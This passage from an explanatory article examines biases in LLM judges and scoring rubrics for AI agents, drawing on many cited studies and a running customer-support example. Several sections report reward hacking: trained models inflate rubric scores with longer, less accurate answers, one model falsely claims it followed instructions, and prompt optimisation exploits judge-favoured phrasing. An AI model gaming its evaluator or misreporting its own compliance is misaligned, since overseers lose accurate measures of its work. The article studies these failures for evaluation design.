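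Rubrics written for chatbots leave out even more when applied to agents. In *AdaRubric* (2026), which presents a method for generating a new rubric for each task, five experts rated rubrics for 60 agent tasks such as using websites and calling tools. For covering what mattered, they gave generic chatbot rubrics 1.6 out of 5 and expert-designed rubrics 4.5. The expert rubrics included dimensions that no chatbot rubric would need, such as handling a website's rate limits.

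### One quality counted several times

A team worried about thin answers might score completeness, depth and thoroughness separately, but all three scores tend to rise as an answer gets longer. If the other two dimensions are accuracy and tone, length influences 60% of the average score. Adding conciseness as a sixth dimension wouldn't fix this, because an extra paragraph that raises three scores by a point each and lowers conciseness by a point would still raise the average by a third of a point.

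The headphones rubric also rewards length, though less visibly, because an answer needs more words to get full marks for completeness, structure and empathy.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) shows that checklists of yes/no criteria have this problem too. It sorts a rubric's criteria into dimensions and rewrites the total score as a weighted average of the dimension scores, where each dimension's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. If twelve criteria concern coverage and three concern style, all weighted equally, coverage counts four times as much as style, although nobody chose that ratio.

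Most checklists seem to mainly reward answers for what they include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used an LLM to classify 12,956 criteria for medical and science answers. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that forbid something, or that require the judge to check whether a statement is true, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, whose criteria came from physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it's much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or slightly false.

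A longer answer is then more likely to meet any given criterion by chance, as Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. Answer B might mention the repair policy only because it covers so many topics.

### A stand-in that is easier to see

Trustworthiness is hard to score, so a rubric may count citations instead. Suppose the rubric for a research agent gives a report 5 for trustworthiness if it cites at least eight sources. A report can earn that 5 by citing eight news articles that all repeat one press release, while a report that quotes the one relevant regulation gets a low score. Anthropic's judge for its research system avoids this problem by checking the sources instead of counting them.

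A rubric can likewise reward disclaimers as a proxy for safety and headings as a proxy for clarity. The team chose these features because they often accompany good answers, but an agent can produce them without the quality they are meant to indicate.

Agreement with a reference answer can also be a poor measure of what users value. *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge* (Pasquali, 2025) describes a question-answering system that scored 55% for correctness, although users preferred it more than 70% of the time. The metric, modelled on one in the evaluation toolkit Ragas, counted every fact that wasn't in the reference answer as an error. On an F1 score, a common way of combining such counts, an answer that gives all three facts in the reference and three other true ones scores only 0.67. The team switched to a metric that sorts answers by whether they match the expert-approved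 answer, cover part of it, add to it or contradict it, and the system's measured accuracy rose to 78%.

This is one practitioner's account, and it doesn't give the number of users or questions. The share of correct answers and the share of user preferences measure different things, so 78% isn't more credible just because it is closer to 70%. Even without these figures, the old metric was clearly wrong to count true statements as errors. Pasquali's users also liked the kind of extra information that the headphones customer didn't want, so a team can't assume that shorter answers are always better.

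### The company's goals mixed into "quality"

The shop might want its agent to mention the extended warranty. If the team adds "offers a relevant product" to the rubric, the quality score will rise as the agent makes more sales pitches. The shop may have good reasons to track pitches, but a quality score that includes them no longer shows how well the agent serves customers, because a fall could mean either worse answers or fewer pitches.

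A judge can also start grading by business priority without anyone intending it. The blog post *We Found Our LLM Judge Was Grading Based on Goals, Not Quality* describes a project that runs AI agents in scheduled work sessions and has a judge grade each session from its log. Sessions run with gptme counted as having produced real work 48% of the time, compared with 88% for sessions run with Claude Code. The developers first suspected faulty gptme logs but found nothing wrong with them. They then compared the judge's written reasons for 15 low-graded gptme sessions and 15 high-graded Claude Code sessions. In 13 of the low-graded cases, the reasons included the work's failure to advance the project's revenue goals. One of these sessions was described as "useful maintenance work", and none of the reasons described the work itself as poor.

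The post may attribute too much of the gap to this. Eight of the 15 high-graded sessions drew the same complaint, and the two programs mostly ran different models. Sessions with Claude Opus had an average grade of 0.66, while those with Claude Sonnet and two DeepSeek models averaged just under 0.49, so Opus may simply have done better work. Some of the post's figures are also inconsistent. But the judge's reasons show that it was grading two things at once, and the developers plan to score them separately.

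### An average that offsets a wrong fact

Answer B loses one point on accuracy for saying "may", but it gains six points on the other dimensions. An even worse reply, Answer C, could be as warm as B and wrongly tell the customer that they have 60 days to return opened headphones. If it got full marks for everything except accuracy, it would still beat A by 4.0 to 3.5, and the customer would post the headphones to the shop only to have the return refused.

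Few customers would trade a point of accuracy for a point of empathy. If the other three dimensions split the remaining weight equally, A would beat C only if accuracy had more than a third of the total weight, and would beat B only if accuracy had more than two-thirds.

A rubric's weights can also affect whether a model appears to outperform people. *REMOR* (2025) describes a model that writes peer reviews of scientific papers. After the first stage of training, its reviews scored higher than human reviewers' when every quality had equal weight, but slightly lower when the weights came from people's preferences between reviews.

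### Criteria written before anyone has read the answers

Many of these faults would be obvious to someone who had just read 50 of the agent's answers. But teams often write the rubric before reading the answers, or ask a domain expert or an LLM to write it, because they can't start scoring without it.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for an LLM's output. The LLM had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence. The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the person to mark some outputs as good or bad, and keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

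The participants kept changing their criteria as they read, because people find out what their grading criteria are by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first failed any output that contained anything other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had to rethink what the hashtag rule was for after noticing that some outputs had "#Nike" and others "Nike".

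These changes may not all be improvements. The participants who moved from "all" to "most" may have realised what mattered to them, or they may have become used to the model's mistakes. They were also developers with up to 40 minutes to explore the tool, and the eventual users of such a system could want something different.

Criteria suggested by a model may also sound sensible without mattering to anyone. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system on two tasks. For product descriptions, the automatic system wrote nine checks, which caught 49% of the bad outputs. EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria the researchers had chosen, caught 73% with the same rate of false alarms. For summaries of medical calls, the automatic system added a check for neutral tone that the researchers hadn't wanted, and its checks caught no more bad outputs than EvalGen's. The researchers'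 criteria had an advantage in both tasks because the researchers also decided which outputs were bad.

People can write good criteria for a single request without seeing any answers. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote a short list of yes/no checks for each of 1,147 requests, working from the request alone so that the answers wouldn't influence them. A request for a walking tour for elderly people, for example, implies rest breaks and accessible routes even if it doesn't mention them. Judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the answer people preferred about 58% of the time, and human-written rubrics raised that by 27 points. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pairs.

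The annotators had the advantage of knowing the exact request, whereas the headphones team's support rubric has to work for thousands of questions that nobody has asked yet. Reading real answers is probably the only way to find out how the criteria in such a general rubric will work in practice.

### How optimising the score enlarges the bias

A small rubric bias can matter because teams use the scores to choose between prompts, models and candidate answers, and some train models on them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, so an increase in any of the three can raise the score.

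We can ignore noise and assume that quality and bias vary independently from answer to answer, following normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The score then has a correlation of 0.89 with quality, which most teams would be pleased with. If the agent writes 100 candidate answers and the team's software keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will on average be 2.2 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in bias. Choosing by score therefore improves quality, but it also gives customers answers that are consistently longer or warmer than the agent would normally write.

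When answers have little room left to improve in quality, further score gains come mainly from the judge's bias. Answer A already has full marks for accuracy, so it can gain the remaining 1.5 points only from completeness, structure and empathy. If a team edits its agent's prompt every week and keeps whichever version scores higher, the agent's answers will gradually change from ones like A to ones like B.

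Scores can also affect which evidence the team collects. In the project whose judge graded by business priority, an algorithm used the grades to send more work to the software and models with the best record. The developers worried that low grades for gptme would lead to fewer gptme sessions, leaving them less evidence for correcting the grades.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the same failure can occur whether a team changes the model's weights, selects among its outputs or edits its prompt. In one of its examples, from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an automatic improvement process found phrasing that the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, and the scores alone gave no way to tell this from a real improvement. The paper's evidence consists of individual cases and includes no controlled experiment comparing the three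 methods.

The most detailed experiments involve reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on medical questions. Their stronger training judge agreed with the majority verdict of three leading models on 92% of criteria, so it made fairly few mistakes. The three leading models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

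After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, on a scale from 1 to 7, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. They were also 2.8 times as long. The model satisfied more of the criteria that reward including something (42.5% of them by weight, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others.

Mahmoud and colleagues call the second comparison "rubric-free", but its prompt included a conciseness score and an instruction to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment shows that training on one reasonable standard can make a model much worse by another. Because no patients or doctors compared the two models, we don't know which standard the answers' readers would choose.

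Xia and colleagues found a similar conflict within a single rubric. When they trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on chat requests, its total rubric score kept rising while its score on the conciseness criteria, which were part of that total, steadily fell. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that an LLM judges, the model's win rate rose from 61.75% to a peak of 70.79%, then averaged 67.41% over the last third of training. When the researchers gave each dimension equal influence, that average was 72.46%, but the total rubric score followed almost the same path, so a team watching only the rubric score couldn't have told which model was better.

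When one judge's scores rise during training while another's fall, the cause must be something that changes in the answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge's fixed harshness or leniency shifts all its scores by the same amount, so it can't make the two judges' scores move in opposite directions.

Training on a rubric can change a model's answers in ways that are easy to see. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model trained on one rubric-based reward ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work, and in 56 of these it stated that it had followed the instructions. Before this training, the model ended 10 answers this way and made the claim once. The trained model also broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters, largely because of the lines it added around its answers. Models trained on the other rewards in the study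 rarely made such claims, so training on rubrics doesn't inevitably produce this habit.

In other experiments, training on a rubric also improved answers by standards independent of that rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) doesn't count the rubric score as evidence, because training is bound to raise it. Two judges that didn't use the rubric rated the rubric-trained models about 0.01 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than similar models trained without it. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-expert raters who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained model's answers in 50.7% of comparisons and the original model's in 8.7%.

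Goel and colleagues ran the most thorough test with people, with mixed results. They trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that an LLM had extracted from published papers. Early training runs made the plans much longer, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words. For 100 research goals, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But the trained model won only 43.7% of comparisons on how clear the plan was to follow, and 36.4% on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps. The rubrics had encouraged plans with too much in them, even though the experts judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

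The model in that study graded its own plans during training, and those grades kept rising. From about step 120, a stronger model's grades stopped rising with them, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues gave the experts plans from step 100, so the 70% preference applies to the model before the two sets of grades diverged.

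## Errors the judge model adds to the rubric

Answer B beat Answer A by 1.25 points when the judge applied the rubric correctly, but a real judge can add errors. If it gives B 5 for accuracy instead of 4 because the headings make the reply look authoritative, B's composite rises to 5.0 and the gap grows to 1.5 points. Correcting the judge's error would remove only 0.25 points of that gap, and removing the other 1.25 would require changing the rubric.

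To tell rubric errors from judge errors, a team can have two or more people score a few dozen answers using the judge's rubric and evidence, without seeing the judge's scores. If the graders agree with one another and reproduce the bad scores, the rubric is at fault. If they agree with one another but not with the judge, the judge is at fault. If they disagree with one another, the rubric is probably too vague to give the judge a clear standard.

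*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) describes a score gap caused by the rubric. Three Korean language and literature majors scored six student essays and 24 LLM essays on a 100-point rubric. The LLM essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, and 8.19 of those points came from spelling and appropriate register, on which the LLM essays nearly always got full marks. People did the scoring, so a better judge model couldn't have closed the gap. A teacher who cares more about ideas than spelling would have to change the rubric's weights.

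The judge, rather than the rubric, seems to have caused the grading errors in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026). Graduate and undergraduate assistants using the same rubric agreed on the quality of students' solutions 86.67% of the time, but the LLM agreed with the graduate assistants only 67.33% of the time. It often found real mistakes but penalized them more harshly than the assistants did. It also marked students down for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip. The assistants knew those conventions and the LLM may not have, so a first fix to try would be adding them to the prompt.

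Rubric bias is corrected by changing the criteria or their weights, whereas correcting judge bias means changing the model, the evidence it receives, the worked examples or the way the software presents the answers. Using the wrong remedy can make things worse. A better judge will apply a bad rubric more faithfully, and a rubric rewritten to offset one model's biases will be wrong again when the team changes models.

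### Formatting, length and position

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured several judge biases with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other plain prose. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or padded answer minus the share in which it chose the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the markdown or padded answer always won.

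| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Longer over shorter, with the combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.28 |

Soumik found a position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, of at most 0.04, but measured it with pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as ties. Order still mattered on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. When Soumik ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted, the share of ties rose by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the judge.

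The preference for markdown is a bias only if readers don't share it. Two people, one of them Soumik, looked at 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five judges and 53% for GPT-4o. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so this is weak evidence of what readers like. The judges' preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, which suggests that some of it reflects how useful headings and lists are. Removing the markdown before judging makes sense if a team's chat window shows plain text, but if users see the formatting, it makes sense to find out first whether they like it.

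The length results are a reason not to add "penalise long answers" to every judge prompt. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred padded answers, but GPT-4o and Claude did not. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which may be chance, but it gives no reason to push Claude further towards short answers. All five judges also chose the complete answer over a cut-off version at least 88% of the time, so much of their preference for longer answers is justified. A blanket penalty could make a judge prefer the cut-off version. It could also hide a rubric fault, such as several dimensions that all reward length.

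Length bias also depends on the prompt. Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain baseline, order swapping, a five-part rubric, step-by-step reasoning and majority votes. A prompt combining the rubric, reasoning and swapping raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain on that benchmark. But it also moved Claude's length score from −0.12 to 0.14 and left its style bias slightly higher, at 0.73, while reasoning alone cut the style bias to 0.49. On LLMBar, where the worse answer in each pair is superficially appealing, the combined prompt lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%. Swapping explains part of this drop, because it turns some correct verdicts into ties.

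Soumik ran these experiments between April and June 2025, so figures for current models could be quite different. A team can check its own judge the same way by padding 50 real answers with filler and scoring both versions with the final prompt.

Judges may be less biased when they have an answer key. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers. Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long, but the two models' average scores differed by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a single question, longer answers did tend to score higher (typical correlation 0.60 to 0.74), probably because they covered more of what the question required.

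Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer changed almost nothing. Removing the official answer too raised scores by 0.074 and lowered the intraclass correlation (the share of score variation due to the answers rather than the judges) from 0.888 to 0.628. With the full rubric, more capable judges (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones. The study shows that the judges were consistent, but no human graded these answers to check whether the scores were right. The headphones judge can check accuracy against the returns policy, but it has no similar reference for empathy, so its own preferences can affect that score more.

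### Favouring answers from the same model family

A judge may be too generous to an agent that runs on the same model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark for programming. Software can check the criteria in both, so the correct verdicts are known. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written the answer themselves. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures would pass more than 15% of its own.

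On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Lin found no self-preference in the exam study, where each model family, if anything, graded the other's answers slightly more leniently. But the study had only one answer-writing model per family, and most of its rubrics included the official answer.

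A judge's bias toward models from its own family matters most when a team is choosing a new model for its agent, because a candidate from that family may score higher without giving better answers. The team should use a judge from a family that isn't among the candidates. Comparing two prompts for the same agent model carries less risk, since any bias applies to both.

### Verdicts that don't follow the answer

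The judge may also barely use the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a judge's pass or fail verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the question or the answer. On HealthBench, the classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5.

This can happen even if the judge makes no errors, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most replies to the headphones customer will answer the question, but few will mention the two-year repair policy. Someone who knew only the criteria could therefore predict many correct verdicts.

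Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a second test. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the judge scored both. The judge scored the satisfying answer higher in only 37.7% of pairs, scored both the same in 44.4%, and scored the violating answer higher in 17.8%. Overall, it passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it.

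They also kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. These figures are harder to interpret because an answer can fail both versions. A reply that never mentions seeing a doctor satisfies neither "recommends seeing a doctor" nor "advises against seeing a doctor", so it would be correct to fail it on both. Most of the unchanged verdicts were fails.

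The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed answers and criteria. The researchers checked the reversals by hand, but some of the judge's apparent errors could still be Mistral's. The results are a good reason to test a judge this small before using it, but they provide little evidence about the best current models.

No one seems to have repeated the test on current frontier judges, but some related results are more encouraging. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), newer models judged whether content was safe under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Switching policies changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and at least 99% of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected. Moving an exception elsewhere in the policy, which shouldn't matter, had a much smaller effect (6% to 9%). In Lin's study, the main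 judges scored a blank answer sheet zero all 432 times and the official answers 0.99 on average.

A judge model can tell a blank page from a perfect answer far more easily than it can tell "may arrive" from "will arrive". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested such subtle edits and found that judges missed most of them. A team can run its own version of the test by changing one important fact in each of 50 good answers, such as 30 days to 60, and counting how often the accuracy score falls.

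### Stricter than experts on single criteria

Judges can also follow the answer closely but demand more than people do. Goel and colleagues had experts check research plans against individual rubric items and compared the experts' verdicts with those of three frontier models. The models agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' fails but only 22% to 49% of their passes. Experts passed about 80% of the items for the trained model's plans, while the models' agreement rates on those plans imply that they would have passed only about 25% to 40%.

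The grading procedure may explain much of this gap. The experts generally passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The models had to list every violation of seven general guidelines, such as cost efficiency and a well-justified rationale, and fail the item if they found any. The gap therefore doesn't show that language models tend to grade harshly. In *Agent-ValueBench*, the judge's most common error was being too generous.

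A judge that is too strict with every answer does little harm when a team is only comparing two versions of its agent, because both lose points. It matters if the team has a fixed pass mark or reports the score as the share of good answers. Strictness toward only some kinds of answer also matters, and adding a constant to the scores wouldn't fix it. For example, the LLM that graded proofs gave lower marks to some solutions that differed from the instructor's, so an agent could lose points for finding a valid new approach.

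### Why agreement among judges isn't enough

LLM judges often make the same errors. Trusting a verdict shared by three judges is cheaper than hiring human graders, but it relies on the judges' errors being independent. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between two human raters, and between a judge and a human rater.

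| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% as well as people agreed with one another. A team that looked only at agreement among the judges might wrongly conclude that they were as good as human raters. On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify, the judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another.

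Adding judges helps less than one might hope. Suppose that all scores are standardised, every pair of judges has a correlation of r_JJ, and every judge has a correlation of r_JH with a given person. The average of k judges has a covariance of r_JH with that person and a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r_JJ) / k. Its correlation with the person is therefore:

r_JH · √k / √(1 + (k − 1)r_JJ)

For linguistic acceptability, one judge's ratings correlate with a person's at 0.21, and the average of five judges' ratings correlates at 0.30. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between judges but not the ones they share, so the correlation approaches a limit as judges are added. That limit is r_JH / √r_JJ, or 0.35, where r_JH is the correlation between a judge and a person and r_JJ is the correlation between two judges. An unlimited panel of these judges would predict a person's rating about as well as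 one other person does (0.36), and less well than the average of five people would (0.51).

Training didn't solve this either. On a set of health questions, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on human labels. The spread of the models' scores grew from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but their average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

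Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors in newer judges too. On all seven of their graded sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. In the cases where Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities, was most confident but wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Checking Jev's answers with an LLM judge would have caught almost none of these mistakes, and more expensive models from the same companies also repeated them.

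Judges that agree closely with one another can still be as good as people. On four of the six graded sets with several raters, the judges agreed with the average human label slightly more than each rater agreed with the average of the others. This comparison favours the judges a little, because their target averaged one more rating and so contained less noise. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their analysis by setting one rater aside and comparing both that rater and the judge with the average of the other two.

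### The same verdict for a different reason

Even when a judge model and an expert reach the same verdict, their reasons may differ. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could spot medical answers that left out something a patient needed. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights, and a clinician and the judge both found the reply incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's reason was the lack of advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia.

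When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they gave the same main reason in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping reasons in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. A language model, GPT-5 Mini, sorted these reasons, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a team that revised its agent using the judge's reasons would often add something the clinician considered optional and leave out what the clinician had asked for.

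The judges were also poor at separating complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. Adding worked examples and instructions to look for omissions made Llama 3.3 70B stricter, raising the share of incomplete HealthBench answers it flagged from 27% to 68%. But its AUC hardly changed (0.65 before, 0.64 after), so it was no better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

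Judge bias may not fully explain the disagreement, because the clinicians didn't use the judges' rubrics. In one of the two datasets, they listed what each answer had left out and how much harm that could do. In the other, they wrote criteria, and GPT-4.1 decided which ones the answers met. To find out how much of the disagreement came from the judges, clinicians would have to score the same answers with the judges' rubrics and write down their reasons.

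## How closely judge scores follow users' ratings and choices

Most of the people in the studies so far graded conversations that someone else had held. Much less research compares a judge's scores with what the users themselves did, such as the star ratings they gave or the purchases they made. The results look contradictory at first. Overall judge scores have correlations below 0.3 with individual users' ratings or purchases, yet at Nubank, customers gave higher scores to versions of an agent with fewer judged failures.

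### Sales on a matchmaking platform

The matchmaking study by Chen and colleagues compared scores on a seven-dimension rubric with sales. It used conversations from a platform where parents look for partners for their adult children. Consultants try to sell the parents memberships over chat, at prices from 469 yuan a month to 1,688 yuan a year. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 of these conversations from 1 to 5 on each dimension. According to the platform's records, 25 had led to a purchase and 35 had not. All the consultants in this sample were human, although the platform uses the same rubric for its AI agent.

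| Dimension | Weight | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Need elicitation (finding out what the parent wants) | 20% | 0.368 |
| Pacing (knowing when to press on and when to pause) | 20% | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.156 |
| Objection handling | 15% | 0.143 |
| Brand consistency | 5% | 0.138 |
| Contextual memory (using what the parent said earlier) | 10% | 0.018 |
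| Composite | | 0.272 |

Of the seven dimensions tested, only pacing and need elicitation were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The composite averaged 2.82 for conversations that ended in a purchase and 2.46 for the others. Given how much the scores varied, a randomly chosen conversation that ended in a purchase would score higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't about 65% of the time.

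The composite did worse than its two best dimensions, as the dilution formula predicts. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance, and with 60 conversations the 95% confidence interval around 0.368 is roughly 0.12 to 0.57. They also call the 0.272 composite "equal-weighted", although its weights range from 5% to 20%. With truly equal weights, the correlation was 0.230.

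Chen and colleagues then tried giving pacing 40% of the weight and contextual memory none, which raised the correlation to 0.351, still no better than using pacing or need elicitation alone. They had based the new weights on an earlier pilot in which need elicitation seemed unimportant, so they cut its weight from 20% to 10%, but it turned out to be the best predictor. They also fitted weights to 45 of the conversations and tested them on the other 15, repeating this four times with different groups. The fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.294 with purchases, compared with 0.179 for equal weights. They did better than equal weights in three of the four rounds, but this is weak evidence because the results varied so much between rounds (a standard deviation of about 0.4).

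In the pilot, conversations that ended without a sale had a higher average score than those that ended in one (2.70 compared with 2.48). But the pilot mixed ten conversations by the AI agent with four by human consultants, and all three sales were by humans, partly because the researchers had favoured successful conversations when choosing the human ones. Any quality on which the AI scored higher, such as contextual memory (an average of 3.70, compared with 2.60 for the humans), would therefore seem to put buyers off. In the larger sample, which had only human consultants, conversations that ended in a sale had the higher average. A team that mixes human and AI conversations can guard against this problem by checking the relationship between scores and sales within each group before pooling them.

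Even in the larger sample, good pacing may not have caused the sales. The judge read the whole conversation, including the parent's replies. A parent who already intends to buy will answer questions readily and seldom refuse, which makes the consultant look well paced. Chen and colleagues had no measure of how keen the parent was at the start. Conversation length doesn't explain the result, because controlling for the number of messages strengthened it. Each extra point for pacing was then associated with 3.18 times the odds of a sale, up from 2.71. They suggest scoring only the early part of a conversation and testing whether that score predicts the sale.

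A purchase also doesn't mean that the customer was satisfied. The 25 sales came from a pool that the researchers call "golden" conversations. In half of these conversations, trust broke down after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. Consultants routinely used scarcity to hurry parents into paying, and some elderly parents bought on impulse late at night. A rubric tuned to predict sales would count all of these purchases as successes. Satisfaction doesn't always rise with task success either. In *GAUGE* (2026), the two had a correlation of −0.147 across 150 transcripts.

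### Personalised research reports

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studies MyScholarQA, an agent that writes literature reports for a particular researcher. The agent reads papers the researcher has chosen and writes a profile of the researcher's interests. When the researcher asks a question, it proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics, and then writes the report using the ones the researcher approves.

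The team first tested the agent, MyScholarQA, on invented users, which they created by pairing research questions with sets of published papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results. The judge seemed trustworthy because its yes/no verdicts matched one researcher's 82% to 97% of the time on the measures they checked. MyScholarQA came first or second among six systems on four of five measures of report quality.

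Then 21 computer scientists who regularly use such tools each spent 90 minutes with the agent, bringing their own papers and questions. They were satisfied with 73% of what they reviewed. Balepur and colleagues sorted the complaints about the rest and found nine common flaws that their automatic measures had missed. For example, 44% of complaints about proposed changes to the report were that the change was too narrow, and 38% of complaints about the reports themselves were that the text was too vague to be informative. Some profiles described a trait of one paper as though it applied to all the person's work. Such a statement could easily pass the judge, which had checked whether each statement in a profile contradicted the papers it cited.

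These flaws might have been missing from the rubric, so the researchers tested whether judges could find them when told what to look for. They matched each output a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one chosen for its similar style. Four LLM judges received the material the user had seen, a definition of the flaw and six worked examples, and predicted whether the user would be satisfied. Always answering "yes" would be right two-thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better. Using fewer examples didn't help, and neither did dropping the definitions and asking only whether the user would be satisfied.

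This is a demanding test. A judge that flagged half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones would be right 67% of the time, the same as always answering "yes", even though its verdicts contained some information. All the complaints concerned one system, and one researcher did most of the sorting. Participants were paid to comment aloud on every item, so they probably raised more objections than they would have in ordinary use.

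Personalised reports are also especially hard to judge, because two researchers who ask the same question may want different reports, and the judge has only a few papers from which to guess what each wants. Customers who ask whether they can return opened headphones mostly want the same thing, so a judge should find their satisfaction easier to predict.

### Star ratings for coding agents and job interviews

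In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They applied their evaluation method, PULSE, to more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users. Whenever the agent stopped work, the chat window asked the user to rate it from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, 1,747 in total, and the average rating was 4.07. Those who gave ratings sent more messages than other users, but their sessions were otherwise similar.

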